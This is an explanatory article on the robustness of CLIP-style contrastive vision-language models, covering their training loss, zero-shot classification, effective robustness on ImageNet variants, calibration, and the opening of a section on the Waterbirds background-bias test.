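# Robustness tests of contrastive vision-language models: object location, misleading backgrounds and distribution shift

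## How contrastive models classify images and how robustness is scored

Contrastive vision-language models are neural networks that learn to match images with captions. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and training adjusts both encoders until matching images and captions get similar vectors. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. Other groups have since trained many models by the same method, and researchers often call the whole family CLIP. These models can sort images into categories without having received labeled examples of them. The user writes the category names as text, and the model picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's. Image search and image generation also build on these models, and, according to *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), large vision-language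 models (chatbots that accept images) widely use CLIP as their image encoder.

A classifier is robust to the extent that it stays accurate when the kind of images it receives changes. Researchers mostly measure this on variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes, and CLIP does well on them. But most of those images have a single label for a single object, so they leave largely untested how much a model relies on the background and whether it recognizes an object near the edge of the frame or next to another object. These behaviors depend on how contrastive models are trained and how they reduce an image to one vector.

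### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, without labeling any by hand. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

Training processes these pairs in batches of 32,768. The image encoder turns each picture in the batch into an embedding, a vector with a fixed number of entries, and the text encoder does the same with each caption. The training code then scales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of any two equals their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

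A batch of N pairs gives an N × N table of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is small when each diagonal entry stands out from the rest of its row and column. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, it reads:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

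Here x_i is the embedding of image i, y_i is the embedding of its caption, and t is a positive scale factor. The first fraction is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It gives the probability that caption i, out of all N captions in the batch, belongs to image i. The second fraction gives the probability that image i, out of all N images, belongs to caption i. If all similarities were equal, each fraction would be 1/32,768 and the loss would be about 10.4. The loss would be 0 if the model gave every correct match a probability of 1.

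The scale t matters because cosine similarities occupy a narrow range, so a softmax over the raw values would be nearly flat. Training adjusts t along with the model's other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 (the inverse of the temperature they report, 0.07) and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

SigLIP, Zhai and colleagues' model family, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid loss, which judges each possible image-text pair in the batch separately as matching or not. Both losses treat a caption as unrelated to every image except its own. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is "usually noisy and imperfect". A batch of many thousands of web images may well contain several dogs on lawns, so the caption for one could also describe the others.

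Radford and colleagues chose the matching task because it made training more efficient. They first tried to train a model that predicts the caption's words, but it learned to recognize ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicts only which words occur, regardless of order. Replacing the baseline's word prediction with the matching task made learning another four times as efficient. But matching is also an easier task, and anything in the picture that helps single out the right caption lowers the loss, including the snow in a photograph of a snowplow.

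### Zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification applies the model's ability to match images and texts to a new set of texts. The user puts each class name in a dataset into a sentence, called the prompt. Radford and colleagues recommend "A photo of a {label}." as the default template. The text encoder computes one embedding per class, which is reused for every image. For each new image, the image encoder computes an embedding, and the program takes its cosine similarity with every class embedding, multiplies the results by the scale t, and applies a softmax over the classes. The most probable class becomes the label. Mathematically, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labeled examples. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet's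 1.28 million labeled images.

The wording of the prompt affects the result. A bare class name can be ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, both of which are ImageNet classes, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Most captions in the training data are also sentences rather than single words. The default template added 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 different templates, such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5. Appending "a type of pet" helped on a dataset of pets. CLIP's accuracy therefore depends on the list of classes and the prompts as well as the model, so two papers that test the same model on the same pictures can report different numbers.

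A small calculation with invented similarities shows how the scale works. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." and 0.25 with the same sentence about a bulldog. In CLIP the scale is 100, as Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TextRegion*, note, so the scores become 28 and 25. The softmax depends only on their difference:

$$P(\text{boxer})=\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 0.95$$

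The model gives about 95% to the boxer and 5% to the bulldog, although the two similarities differ by only 0.03, or less than two degrees of angle. Without the scale, the probabilities would be 50.7% and 49.3%. If a different background shifted the image embedding slightly, so that the similarities became 0.26 and 0.27, the model would wrongly choose the bulldog, with a probability of 73%.

The probabilities also depend on which other texts are on the list. Adding a third class with a similarity of 0.28 to the first example lowers the boxer's probability from 95% to 49%, although the picture and its embedding are unchanged. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, a picture of something not on the list still gets a label. SigLIP models could in principle return "none of these", because they are trained on separate yes-or-no questions, but *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the softmax over classes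 as the typical choice for them too.

### From patches to one embedding

Most of the CLIP models in the tests use a vision transformer as image encoder. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It takes the transformer from language processing and treats small square patches of an image the way a language model treats words. An image of H × W pixels, cut into patches of P × P pixels, gives HW/P² patches. The number after the slash in a model's name is P, so at 224 × 224 pixels ViT-B/32 works with 49 patches and a "/16" model with 196.

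The encoder turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's place in the grid. At the start of training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. Older convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in the image, so a shifted object produces a shifted but otherwise similar response. A vision transformer has much less of this property built in and must learn from data that a dog in the corner is the same thing as a dog in the middle. The tokens then pass through layers in which each token gathers information from all the others by attention, a weighted sum whose weights the network computes separately for each image.

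At the end there are still dozens or hundreds of patch tokens, but the loss uses a single embedding. Pooling reduces the tokens to that embedding, and the models do it in different ways.

CLIP's vision transformers use the [CLS] token, an extra vector that enters the network along with the patches. It belongs to no place in the image, and its only job is to collect information from those that do. Xiao and colleagues write out what it collects in the last attention layer:

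$$y_{\text{CLS}}=\alpha_{\text{cls}}\,v_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,v_i$$

Each v_i is a vector computed from patch token i, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1, so more weight on one patch means less on the others. If a model with 49 patches spread its weight evenly over all 50 tokens (the patches plus [CLS]), an object covering two patches would account for 4% of the sum. Real weights are uneven, and earlier layers have already passed information between patches, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much a small object contributes. After further processing, a linear projection turns the [CLS] token into the image embedding.

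Other models average the patch tokens. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) points out that averaging is insensitive to position by construction, whereas the [CLS] token can become so only through training. This applies only to the averaging step, because the patch tokens have already passed through layers that depend on position. A third method, attention pooling, adds a final block that computes a weighted sum of the patch tokens. SigLIP uses such a block instead of a [CLS] token, as do CLIP's convolutional versions, which use the average over all positions to compute the weights.

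Whatever the method, the loss applies only to the pooled embedding. *microCLIP* (2025) notes that CLIP's training therefore optimizes the [CLS] token explicitly, while the patch tokens contribute only through attention. No term in the formula above refers to a place in the image. If the caption is "my dog", the loss is computed from the embedding in the same way wherever the dog stands, even if it is half out of the frame. CLIP's training may even discourage attention to position, since the only change it makes to the images is a random square crop, which can move an object toward the edge while the caption stays the same. The embedding can still retain information about position, and some captions do mention it, but the training objective rewards that information only where it helps to tell captions apart. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, suspect that objects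 away from the center get lost during pooling.

### Distribution shift and spurious correlation

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained or first tested on and the images it processes later. For example, a plant-identification app trained only on photographs of flowers in summer daylight encounters a distribution shift when users start photographing bare twigs in January.

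A spurious correlation is a link between a class and an incidental feature that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. For example, nearly every photograph of a snowplow contains snow, so a model that uses a white road as evidence for "snowplow" will be right most of the time, but it may fail on a snowplow parked at a depot in July. Relying on the link raises accuracy as long as the test images share it. The error appears only under a shift that breaks the link, so an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, cannot detect it.

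Radford and colleagues argue that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, because it never trained on ImageNet. They add in a footnote that it can still exploit spurious correlations that its own training data share with the test set. Web photographs and ImageNet photographs presumably share many of these, such as snowplows appearing in snow.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish synthetic shifts, made by altering existing pictures (for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog), from natural shifts, which come from new, unaltered pictures collected in a different way or in different circumstances. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural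 ones.

### Effective robustness

Comparing models' accuracies on shifted pictures is a poor way to score robustness, because a model can do better on them just by being a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, a drop of 5 points. The other scores 90% and 76%, a drop of 14 points. The second model's one-point lead on the shifted set comes from its higher general accuracy.

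They therefore asked what accuracy to expect under shift from a model with a given standard accuracy. Among 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness, accuracy on the shifted pictures rose with accuracy on ImageNet, very close to a straight line. A new model's effective robustness is its accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts.

The line fits best after a change of scale. The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder to come by. A rise from 50% to 60% is the same step in logits as one from 90% to about 93%. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, compared the options for ImageNet and its later replication, ImageNetV2. A straight line accounted for 98.4% of the variation between models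 on the plain scale and 99.6% on the logit scale. With slope m and intercept c, the predicted accuracy β and the effective robustness ρ of a model f are:

$$\beta(a)=\text{logit}^{-1}\big(m\cdot\text{logit}(a)+c\big),\qquad \rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the slope is 1, the intercept is −1, and a model scores 76% on the reference set. The logit of 0.76 is 1.15. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.15, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of about 54% on the shifted pictures. If the model scores 65% on them, it has about 11 points of effective robustness. If it scores 54%, it has none, because a standard model with the same reference accuracy would also be expected to lose 22 points.

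Real lines differ considerably between shifts. The ImageNetV2 line is one example, and *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) fits another to the average accuracy on five ImageNet variants. The table applies all three lines to the same imaginary model, which has 76% accuracy on the reference set and 65% under shift.

| Line | Slope | Intercept | Predicted accuracy under shift | Effective robustness at 65% |
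|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 | −1 | 54% | 11 points |
| ImageNetV2 (Andreassen and colleagues) | 0.92 | −0.49 | 64% | 1 point |
| Average of five ImageNet variants (Crabbé and colleagues) | 0.76 | −1.49 | 35% | 30 points |

The same pair of accuracies is therefore unremarkable on one shift and exceptional on another, so a figure for effective robustness means little without the name of the shifted test set. An ordinary model also fits the third line. Crabbé and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that scored 70% there and, as the line predicts, 30% on the five variants.

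A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful, because a change could lift it above the line by lowering its standard accuracy more than its shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with the change and the same model without it. On one test of small changes between video frames, models trained to withstand adversarial examples (tiny deliberate alterations of the pixels) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5.

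More data of the same kind does not raise the score. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) varied the size of the training set and found that models moved along the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to rule out dataset size alone as the reason zero-shot CLIP lies so far above the line for ImageNet models.

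The choice of reference set is open to more serious doubt. Unlike the baseline models, CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy may mean different things for the two groups. Crabbé and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues (2023) that used a set of captioned web photographs as the reference instead and found that no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest.

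The points also do not always lie on a line. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it and stronger ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines with a bend between them. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that in datasets with spurious correlations, the relation between the two accuracies stayed curved even on a probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale. Datasets without such correlations gave a straight line. On a test built around misleading backgrounds, a model's distance from a straight line may therefore arise partly because a straight line is the wrong baseline.

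## Accuracy and confidence on the ImageNet variants

Most claims about CLIP's robustness are based on five test sets. All five use class names from ImageNet, so researchers can keep the classes and change only the pictures.

ImageNet-V2 differs least from ImageNet. It follows the procedure behind ImageNet's own test images as closely as possible, and the remaining differences come from the crowdsourcing. ImageNet-R (for "renditions") replaces photographs with paintings, toys, embroidery and other depictions, and ImageNet-Sketch replaces them with black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed real objects with random backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations, so a chair may be lying on its side on a bed.

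The sets also differ in size and number of classes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) lists 30,000 images for ImageNet-R and 7,500 for ImageNet-A, each covering 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 images and covers all 1,000. ObjectNet also has about 50,000, but only 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet. A model choosing among 113 or 200 names has fewer wrong answers to pick from than one choosing among 1,000, so a higher score on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet does not mean that the model recognizes paintings better than photographs.

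Users can also specify the image style in a contrastive model's prompts, which is impossible with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses "This is a sketch of a" followed by the class name for ImageNet-Sketch, and a similar sentence about artistic renderings for ImageNet-R.

### The 2021 comparison

When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, so accuracy on ImageNet could not explain a difference between them on the ImageNet variants.

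| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP averages 73.7% across the five variants, and the ResNet-101 averages 32.5%. The line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to such averages predicts about 35% for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness is nearly 40 points. Fang and colleagues note that no earlier algorithmic change had improved robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet, despite years of work.

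The largest difference in the table is on ImageNet-A, where the comparison is least fair. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that network and learned from the same training images as the ResNet-50, so it was bound to do badly there. Nothing comparable affects the other four sets, and CLIP still leads by an average of 33 points on those.

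### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, captions in training, prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of training images.

Captions were harder to rule out because OpenAI's training images came with captions and ImageNet's came with labels, so comparing the two models changes both the images and the supervision. The researchers needed one set of images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used the addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags the photographers had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, pairs 463,622 ImageNet training images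 with their original text, which contains the class name in 94% of cases.

They then trained a small CLIP model on the images and captions, and the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the images and labels. On most of the shifts, both kinds of model followed the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

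The best CLIP model trained on these captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, 9.1% on ObjectNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. With scores that low, even a real benefit from captions would be hard to detect on some of the test sets.

A second experiment avoids part of the problem by starting from YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP does become robust. It contains 14.8 million Flickr images with English text. Fang and colleagues took an image encoder already trained on these images without the text. The training method was SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. To get labels, they searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class. They then fine-tuned the encoder (trained it further) as an ordinary classifier on those labels.

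This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, although the first contained no language model and used text only to get labels through a simple word search.

The remaining two candidates did no better. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into the model's answers had the same effect. Random guessing is perfectly robust in this sense because its accuracy is equally low on every test set. Models trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses that use only images showed little or no effective robustness.

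The remaining explanation for the robustness is the kind of images used in training. On this account, captions matter indirectly, by letting researchers train on varied web pictures that nobody has sorted into classes. However, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, cite later work by Xue and colleagues in which rich captions did seem to contribute to robustness, so the question is not entirely settled.

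### Which training data help with which shift

If the images are responsible, different collections should produce different kinds of robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources:

| Source | Origin | Image-text pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million |
| LAION | Web pages in the Common Crawl archive | 15 million |
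| Shutterstock | Stock image site | 15 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 12 million |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums | 12 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million |

All six sources gave the same line on ImageNet-V2. They differed on the other sets, and none was best on all of them. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. The content of the sources plausibly explains some of these results. Stock image sites sell a lot of drawings and clip art, and RedCaps consists mostly of photographs of things other than people, which is close to what ObjectNet contains. Wikipedia's images did not consistently beat those from sources with hardly any filtering, despite Wikipedia's careful editing.

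Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing data from YFCC and LAION did not combine the strengths of the two sources. Training on 7.5 million pairs from each gave a line between those of the two sources, and using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line. As they changed the proportions at a fixed total of 15 million pairs, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Combining the outputs of two separately trained models with equal weights also gave results on the mixture's line.

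So adding a second source of training data can make a model less robust than training on the better source alone, even if the extra data raise accuracy. Knowing only that a model was trained on web data is also a poor guide to its robustness, because collections of web images differ greatly. But these experiments don't identify which properties of a collection improve robustness. A model might do well on sketches because it learned what objects look like in general from varied photographs, or just because it had seen many sketches.

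### Removing the drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested these two explanations by removing drawings and similar images from the training data. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, which earlier researchers had reduced to about 200 million pairs by removing near-identical images.

To sort the images, the team labeled 19,000 of them by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. They judged mainly by texture. An image counted as natural if it kept the fine texture of a photograph, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. The team labeled collages, pictures that were mostly text and other unclear cases as ambiguous.

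The team then trained automatic classifiers on the labeled LAION images, requiring that 98% of the held-out images a classifier accepted as natural, or as renditions, belong to that category. With this requirement, the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural images in the held-out set, so most usable photographs were left out. The resulting datasets were LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. The team also cleaned the test sets, because several contained images of the wrong kind.

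They trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, varying only the choice of images. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The photograph column covers ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet, which contains images in several styles. The rendition column covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five other DomainNet styles.

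| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the 200 million | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training set, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rises slightly. If the strict filter had just produced a poor training set, accuracy on photographs should have fallen too.

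Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained only on natural images matched those trained on all of LAION, but on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch they had the lowest effective robustness of all the LAION-trained models compared. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP does well on renditions largely because its training data included renditions.

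The qualifier "largely" is needed because 17.8% is still well above chance. When the team added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore teach models something that carries over to renditions, though much less efficiently than renditions do.

An earlier study, published by Mayilvahanan and other colleagues in 2023, had suggested the opposite. They removed the LAION images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. This was because the removal took out near-copies of the test sketches but left millions of other sketches. Based on the newer classifiers, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

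The main doubt is whether the result holds at larger scale, because these are small ViT-B/32 models and the largest training set has 57 million images, a seventh of what OpenAI used. Mayilvahanan and colleagues answer that the relative loss barely changed between 4 million and 57 million images. The result is therefore likely to hold for OpenAI's model, though nobody has repeated the experiment with 400 million photographs and no drawings.

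### Whether the variants still count as a shift

A ResNet trained on ImageNet has seen very few sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* used classifiers to identify definite renditions, such as sketches and cartoons. They made up only 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, compared with at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images, or about 16 million pictures. A model trained on LAION has probably seen more sketches and cartoons than there are images in ImageNet.

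Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as "in-distribution" for a model trained on general web data, so they define robustness by the difference between two test sets. By this definition, ImageNet-Sketch is still a distribution shift for such a model, because it differs systematically from ImageNet whatever the model has trained on. Effective robustness follows the same definition, and CLIP's high score is a correct measurement of it.

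People usually care about robustness because they want to know how well a model will perform on images unlike its training data. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have lost most of their usefulness for testing this in web-trained models. A high score still suggests that a model will work well for searching a library of drawings, but it gives little reason to expect good performance on, for example, thermal images or an unfamiliar type of medical scan.

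Removing renditions did not reduce effective robustness on the three photographic sets, so the experiment provides no evidence that CLIP's results there come from familiarity with a style. It doesn't rule out familiarity either, because a web collection may well contain many overturned chairs and badly framed kitchen tools, and nobody has sorted LAION by viewpoint or arrangement the way this team sorted it by texture.

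### Calibration

A model that is sometimes wrong is easier to use if its confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. A classifier's confidence is the probability that the softmax assigns to the chosen class. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the labels it assigns with 80% confidence should be correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n test images into M bins by confidence, for example from 80% to 90%, and compares the accuracy in each bin B with the average confidence there:

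$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model labels 600 images with an average confidence of 90% and gets 80% of them right, and labels another 400 with an average confidence of 50% and gets 55% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the images gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where 0 would be perfect calibration. ECE counts only the size of each gap, so it doesn't show that the model is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second.

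Minderer and colleagues (2021) described CLIP as well calibrated. Tu, Deng and Gedeon tested this claim in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, using 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet models. They measured calibration on ImageNet, the five variants and a set of video frames. They extended the study to 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned models in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024).

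CLIP's good calibration turned out to depend on the training data. Minderer and colleagues had looked mainly at models trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were clearly worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. Tu and colleagues also found that models trained on different subsets of LAION could be about equally accurate and still differ in calibration.

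Their figures for one architecture, ViT-L/14, show how much the training data matter. All the training sets below come from the web, and the numbers are averages over ImageNet and its variants.

| Training data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 68% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CommonPool-XL, unfiltered | 72% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered by a CLIP model | 75% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
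| MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| DFN-2B | 78% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The models trained on LAION-2B and on unfiltered CommonPool are equally accurate, but one has almost four times the calibration error of the other. Filtering CommonPool for image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as good matches raised both accuracy and calibration error.

The last column gives the error after temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number, T, before the softmax. In CLIP this is the same as changing the scale t. In the earlier example of the boxer and the bulldog, the scores were 28 and 25, and the model was about 95% confident. With T = 2 the scores become 14 and 12.5, and the confidence falls to 82%. Accuracy stays the same because the division doesn't change the order of the classes.

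Tu and colleagues chose T for each model using half of ImageNet's validation images, then measured calibration on the other half and on the shifted sets. After this correction, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. Much of the apparent difference between training sets therefore came from a badly set scale, which a user can fix with some labeled images.

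More surprisingly, a temperature chosen on ImageNet also worked on the variants, although earlier studies had found that such corrections often fail under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of CLIP models but brought no clear improvement for other models. Even some contrastive models are exceptions. A large version of ViTamin, a later vision-language model, had an accuracy of 79%, but scaling only lowered its ECE from 0.21 to 0.17.

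Fine-tuning on ImageNet tends to make calibration worse. Tu and colleagues report that it raised both classification accuracy and calibration error on every test set they examined. In one sentence of their conference paper, they write that fine-tuning lowered calibration error, but this is probably a mistake, because the sentence appears under a heading about a trade-off between calibration and accuracy.

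Calibration also depends on the fine-tuning method. FLYP, which continues to train with CLIP's contrastive loss, left models overconfident even after temperature scaling. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, raised calibration error slightly, but temperature scaling brought it back down. Methods such as CoOp, which learn a prompt and leave CLIP's weights unchanged, kept calibration roughly as it was. Someone who needs reliable confidence values as well as accuracy would do better with methods that change CLIP less, or should at least recalibrate after fine-tuning.

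### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Developers of image encoders still report results on these sets, usually as one average among many other benchmarks. They often compare their models with SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP. *TuringViT* (2026), a report from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, gives the large SigLIP 2 model's scores as about 83% on ImageNet, 84% on ObjectNet and 75.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI's best model scored 76%, 72% and 60% in 2021. The gains on the two variants are about twice as large as the gain on ImageNet itself.

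*TuringViT* reports that Xpeng's encoder averages 83.6% over ImageNet and the five variants, slightly higher than SigLIP 2, with a tenth of the training data. The same average for OpenAI's 2021 model was 74.1%. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later report by another team at Xpeng, reports the highest averages on ImageNet and four variants for SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, an encoder from Meta. These are developers' own figures, and small differences between them may come from prompts or image resolution.

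Xpeng credits much of its efficiency to better data. Its researchers started from large web collections, including LAION-2B, and discarded poor images. They used other models to write several new captions for each remaining image, then kept the caption that best distinguished it from other images. This fits the earlier finding that training data largely determine performance on these sets. It also makes the scores harder to interpret. Developers who select web data by its effect on well-known benchmarks may improve a model in general, or may mainly add more of what those benchmarks contain, and average scores don't show which happened.

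### What the sets do not record

The standard scores for all five sets measure only whether the model gets the class right, regardless of where the object is or how much of the picture it fills. If a model failed on every small object in the bottom left corner, its average would drop a little, but the score wouldn't show why. In practice it might barely drop, since the objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet tend to be near the middle.

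Calibration scores can hide such failures. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 1,000 pictures, of which 800 show an animal in its usual surroundings and 200 show one somewhere unusual. If it gets 95% of the usual ones and 70% of the unusual ones right, it is correct on 760 + 140 = 900 pictures, or 90%. The calibration error is therefore zero, even though the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the unusual ones.

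The backgrounds in these sets vary, but nobody chose them to mislead a model trained on web data. ObjectNet's backgrounds are random, so a hammer may appear on a bed, without the workbench that usually helps to identify it, but the bed does not suggest any particular wrong tool. ImageNet-A does contain misleading pictures, but they were selected because they misled a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a model with different training data may have learned different associations. CLIP's large lead on ImageNet-A therefore does not rule out that it relies heavily on other background cues. When Tu and colleagues looked separately at ImageNet pictures with unusual backgrounds, CLIP had no advantage over other models. Finding the backgrounds that mislead CLIP requires pictures selected for CLIP's mistakes, or pictures in which the object stays the same while the background changes.

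## Waterbirds and other tests of misleading backgrounds and objects

Waterbirds is the most common test of whether an image classifier relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in 2019, before CLIP existed, to study classifiers trained on unbalanced data. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a landbird, such as a sparrow, or a waterbird, such as a gull, regardless of the background.

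### Four groups and worst-group accuracy

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, give the number of training images in each:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

About 95% of each class appears on its usual background, so a classifier could label about 95% of these images correctly from the background alone. The test set contains a larger share of mismatched images, so that each group has enough images to measure accuracy reliably.

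Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, published all four accuracies for a ViT-B/16 CLIP model trained on LAION data:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 94.8% | 53.4% |
| Waterbirds | 50.7% | 92.0% |

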